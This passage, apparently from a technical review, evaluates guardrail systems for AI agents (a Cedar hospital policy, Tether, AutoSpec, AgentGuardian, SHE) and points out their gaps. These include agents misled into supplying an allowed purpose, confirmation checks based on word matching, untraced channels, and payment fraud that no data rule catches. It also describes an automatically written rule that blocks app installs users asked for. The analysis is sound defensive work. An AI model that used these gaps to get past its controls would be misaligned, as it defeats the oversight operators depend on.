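Some of the published rules guarantee much less than the policy requirements they translate, even though Cedar enforces them perfectly. The policy requires the agent to retrieve only the information it needs, while the Cedar rule forbids requests for more than 50 records at once. The number 50 is not in the policy, and a request for 40 unnecessary records would pass. The policy also allows access to patient data only for patient care, and the Cedar rule checks that any purpose given in a request is "patient care". The agent fills in the purpose itself, so an agent that an attacker has misled can write those words.

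Cedar also evaluates each request with no record of earlier ones. To enforce "confirm with the user before changing a record", a separate program has to read the conversation and report to Cedar whether the user has confirmed. That program looks for certain words and patterns, so the rule is only as reliable as this matching. Mondl and colleagues left out requirements about what the agent says, such as not helping to identify anonymous patients, because Cedar can block the agent's tool calls but not its messages.

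They tested the policy by replaying recorded runs from Hong and colleagues' medical tasks and counting how many it would have stopped. On the 300 ordinary tasks, it stopped between 30 and 58 percent of runs, depending on the agent's tools. Many of those runs only looked up information. It stopped 94 to 100 percent of the runs that tried to change a record. The policy stopped 85 of 86 such runs even where Hong and colleagues' guardrail was already in place.

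Mondl and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that their policy covers more of the requirements. That may be true, but none of the ordinary tasks was an attempt to break the rules, and a policy that refused every change would score 100 percent. The two rules that applied most often both require the user's confirmation before a change. In live use, the agent could respond to the refusal by asking the user to confirm, and then carry on. A replay can't show whether it would, and Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks agents could finish under the policy. Without that measurement, we can't tell whether the policy is thorough or far too strict.

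### Following data through an agent's commands

Agents that type commands into a computer are harder to check than agents with a fixed set of tools. A command that starts a Python script gives little idea of which files the script will read or which websites it will contact. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each command first and then deciding whether to accept the result.

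Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system, so the real files don't change yet. It records the command's calls to the operating system and holds back its network requests. It then translates the record into simple actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload this file", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether applies the changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

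Tether also gives every file a label, such as public or sensitive, and updates the labels as data moves. Suppose a company lets its agent upload public files, and the agent issues three commands:

1. Upload report.txt, which is public. Tether allows this.
2. Copy the sensitive file servers.csv over report.txt. Tether allows this too, but report.txt is now sensitive.
3. Upload report.txt again. Tether blocks this, although the command is identical to the first one.

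The label follows the data even when it is copied through several intermediate files. Cedar alone can't do this, because it keeps no record of the second command when it evaluates the third. When Tether can't determine whether data has moved, it treats the data as moved. For example, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false alarms but makes leaks harder to hide.

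Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, which lets a computer check proofs about it. They proved, for example, that a new rule permitting an action can never override an existing rule that forbids it. A company can also state a property of its own policy, such as "the agent never receives secret data", and try to prove that it holds for sequences of actions of any length. This verification covers Tether's simplified actions, not the computer itself. If the recording misses some unusual way of copying a file, real data can escape even though the proof holds for the model. To look for such gaps, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations and compared the labels that Tether inferred with the correct ones, though such tests can't prove that no gaps remain.

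The evaluation of Tether covered two benchmarks for coding agents, with 344 attack runs and 1,590 harmless ones in total. It used a single policy throughout and changed only the initial labels to suit each task. Among the runs it could trace fully, Tether blocked every attack and wrongly blocked 2.3 percent of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0 percent on the other.

The perfect score leaves out two kinds of run. In the first, the agent used something that Tether can't follow in detail, such as a database or a program running in the background. Tether can detect and block this, but doing so also blocks legitimate uses. In the second, the attack broke no rule about the movement of data. An invoice agent that pays a fraudster through the company's usual payment service sends out no secret data, so a policy about data would not stop it. False alarms also remain a problem where attacks are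 rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent would mean about 50 false alarms for every attack.

### When the agent or its tools change

Ma and colleagues point out that companies update the model behind an agent, add tools and rewrite its instructions, so guardrail rules that once worked well start to raise false alarms or miss new dangers. AutoSpec is meant to be rerun as new labels arrive. Their test doesn't show how well this handles such changes, because they chose the 30 percent of "incoming" tasks at random from the same data, and the agent and its tools stayed the same.

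Permissions inferred from trial runs are especially likely to go out of date because they describe one version of an agent. If a new model searches the web before reading any files, AgentGuardian will block it for using a different order, even if the new order is just as safe. If a company records its trial runs with a weaker model, the guardrail will permit the mistakes the agent makes in those runs. When Abaev and colleagues switched from GPT-4.1 to the smaller GPT-4o mini, the number of ordinary tasks in which the agent itself went wrong rose from 4 to 24 in one application and from 2 to 13 in the other.

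In *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a language model examines an agent's failures after each round of test tasks and edits the agent's instructions, safety rules, notes on past failures or limits on tools. The program keeps an edit only if safety improves and the agent completes at least as many tasks as before. After 20 rounds, the share of successful attacks had fallen from 8.6 to 5.5 percent, and the agent completed more of its tasks under attack. Restoring the original safety rules while keeping the other changes raised the share to 6.4 percent, so the revised rules account for only part of a modest gain. The same language model proposed the edits and judged the results, which may have made the results look better than they were.

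The revised guardrail also made three other models safer than they were with no defence, so it didn't work only on the model it was developed on. But in automatic revision, whoever labels the failures decides what counts as unsafe. In one published example, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app. The benchmark counts installing an app as unsafe, so the language model wrote a rule that lets the agent recommend apps but not install them. Many companies would want that rule, but many users would consider it a fault.

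Written requirements usually last longer, because "confirm before changing a record" doesn't depend on which model runs the agent. The code that enforces them still depends on the tools. Mondl and colleagues' policy permits every action it doesn't specifically forbid, and its confirmation rule lists the tools that can change a record. If the hospital added a tool for deleting records, the rule would not apply to it until someone updated the list. A policy that blocked unlisted tools by default would be safer, because the agent couldn't use a new tool until someone had decided which rules should cover it.
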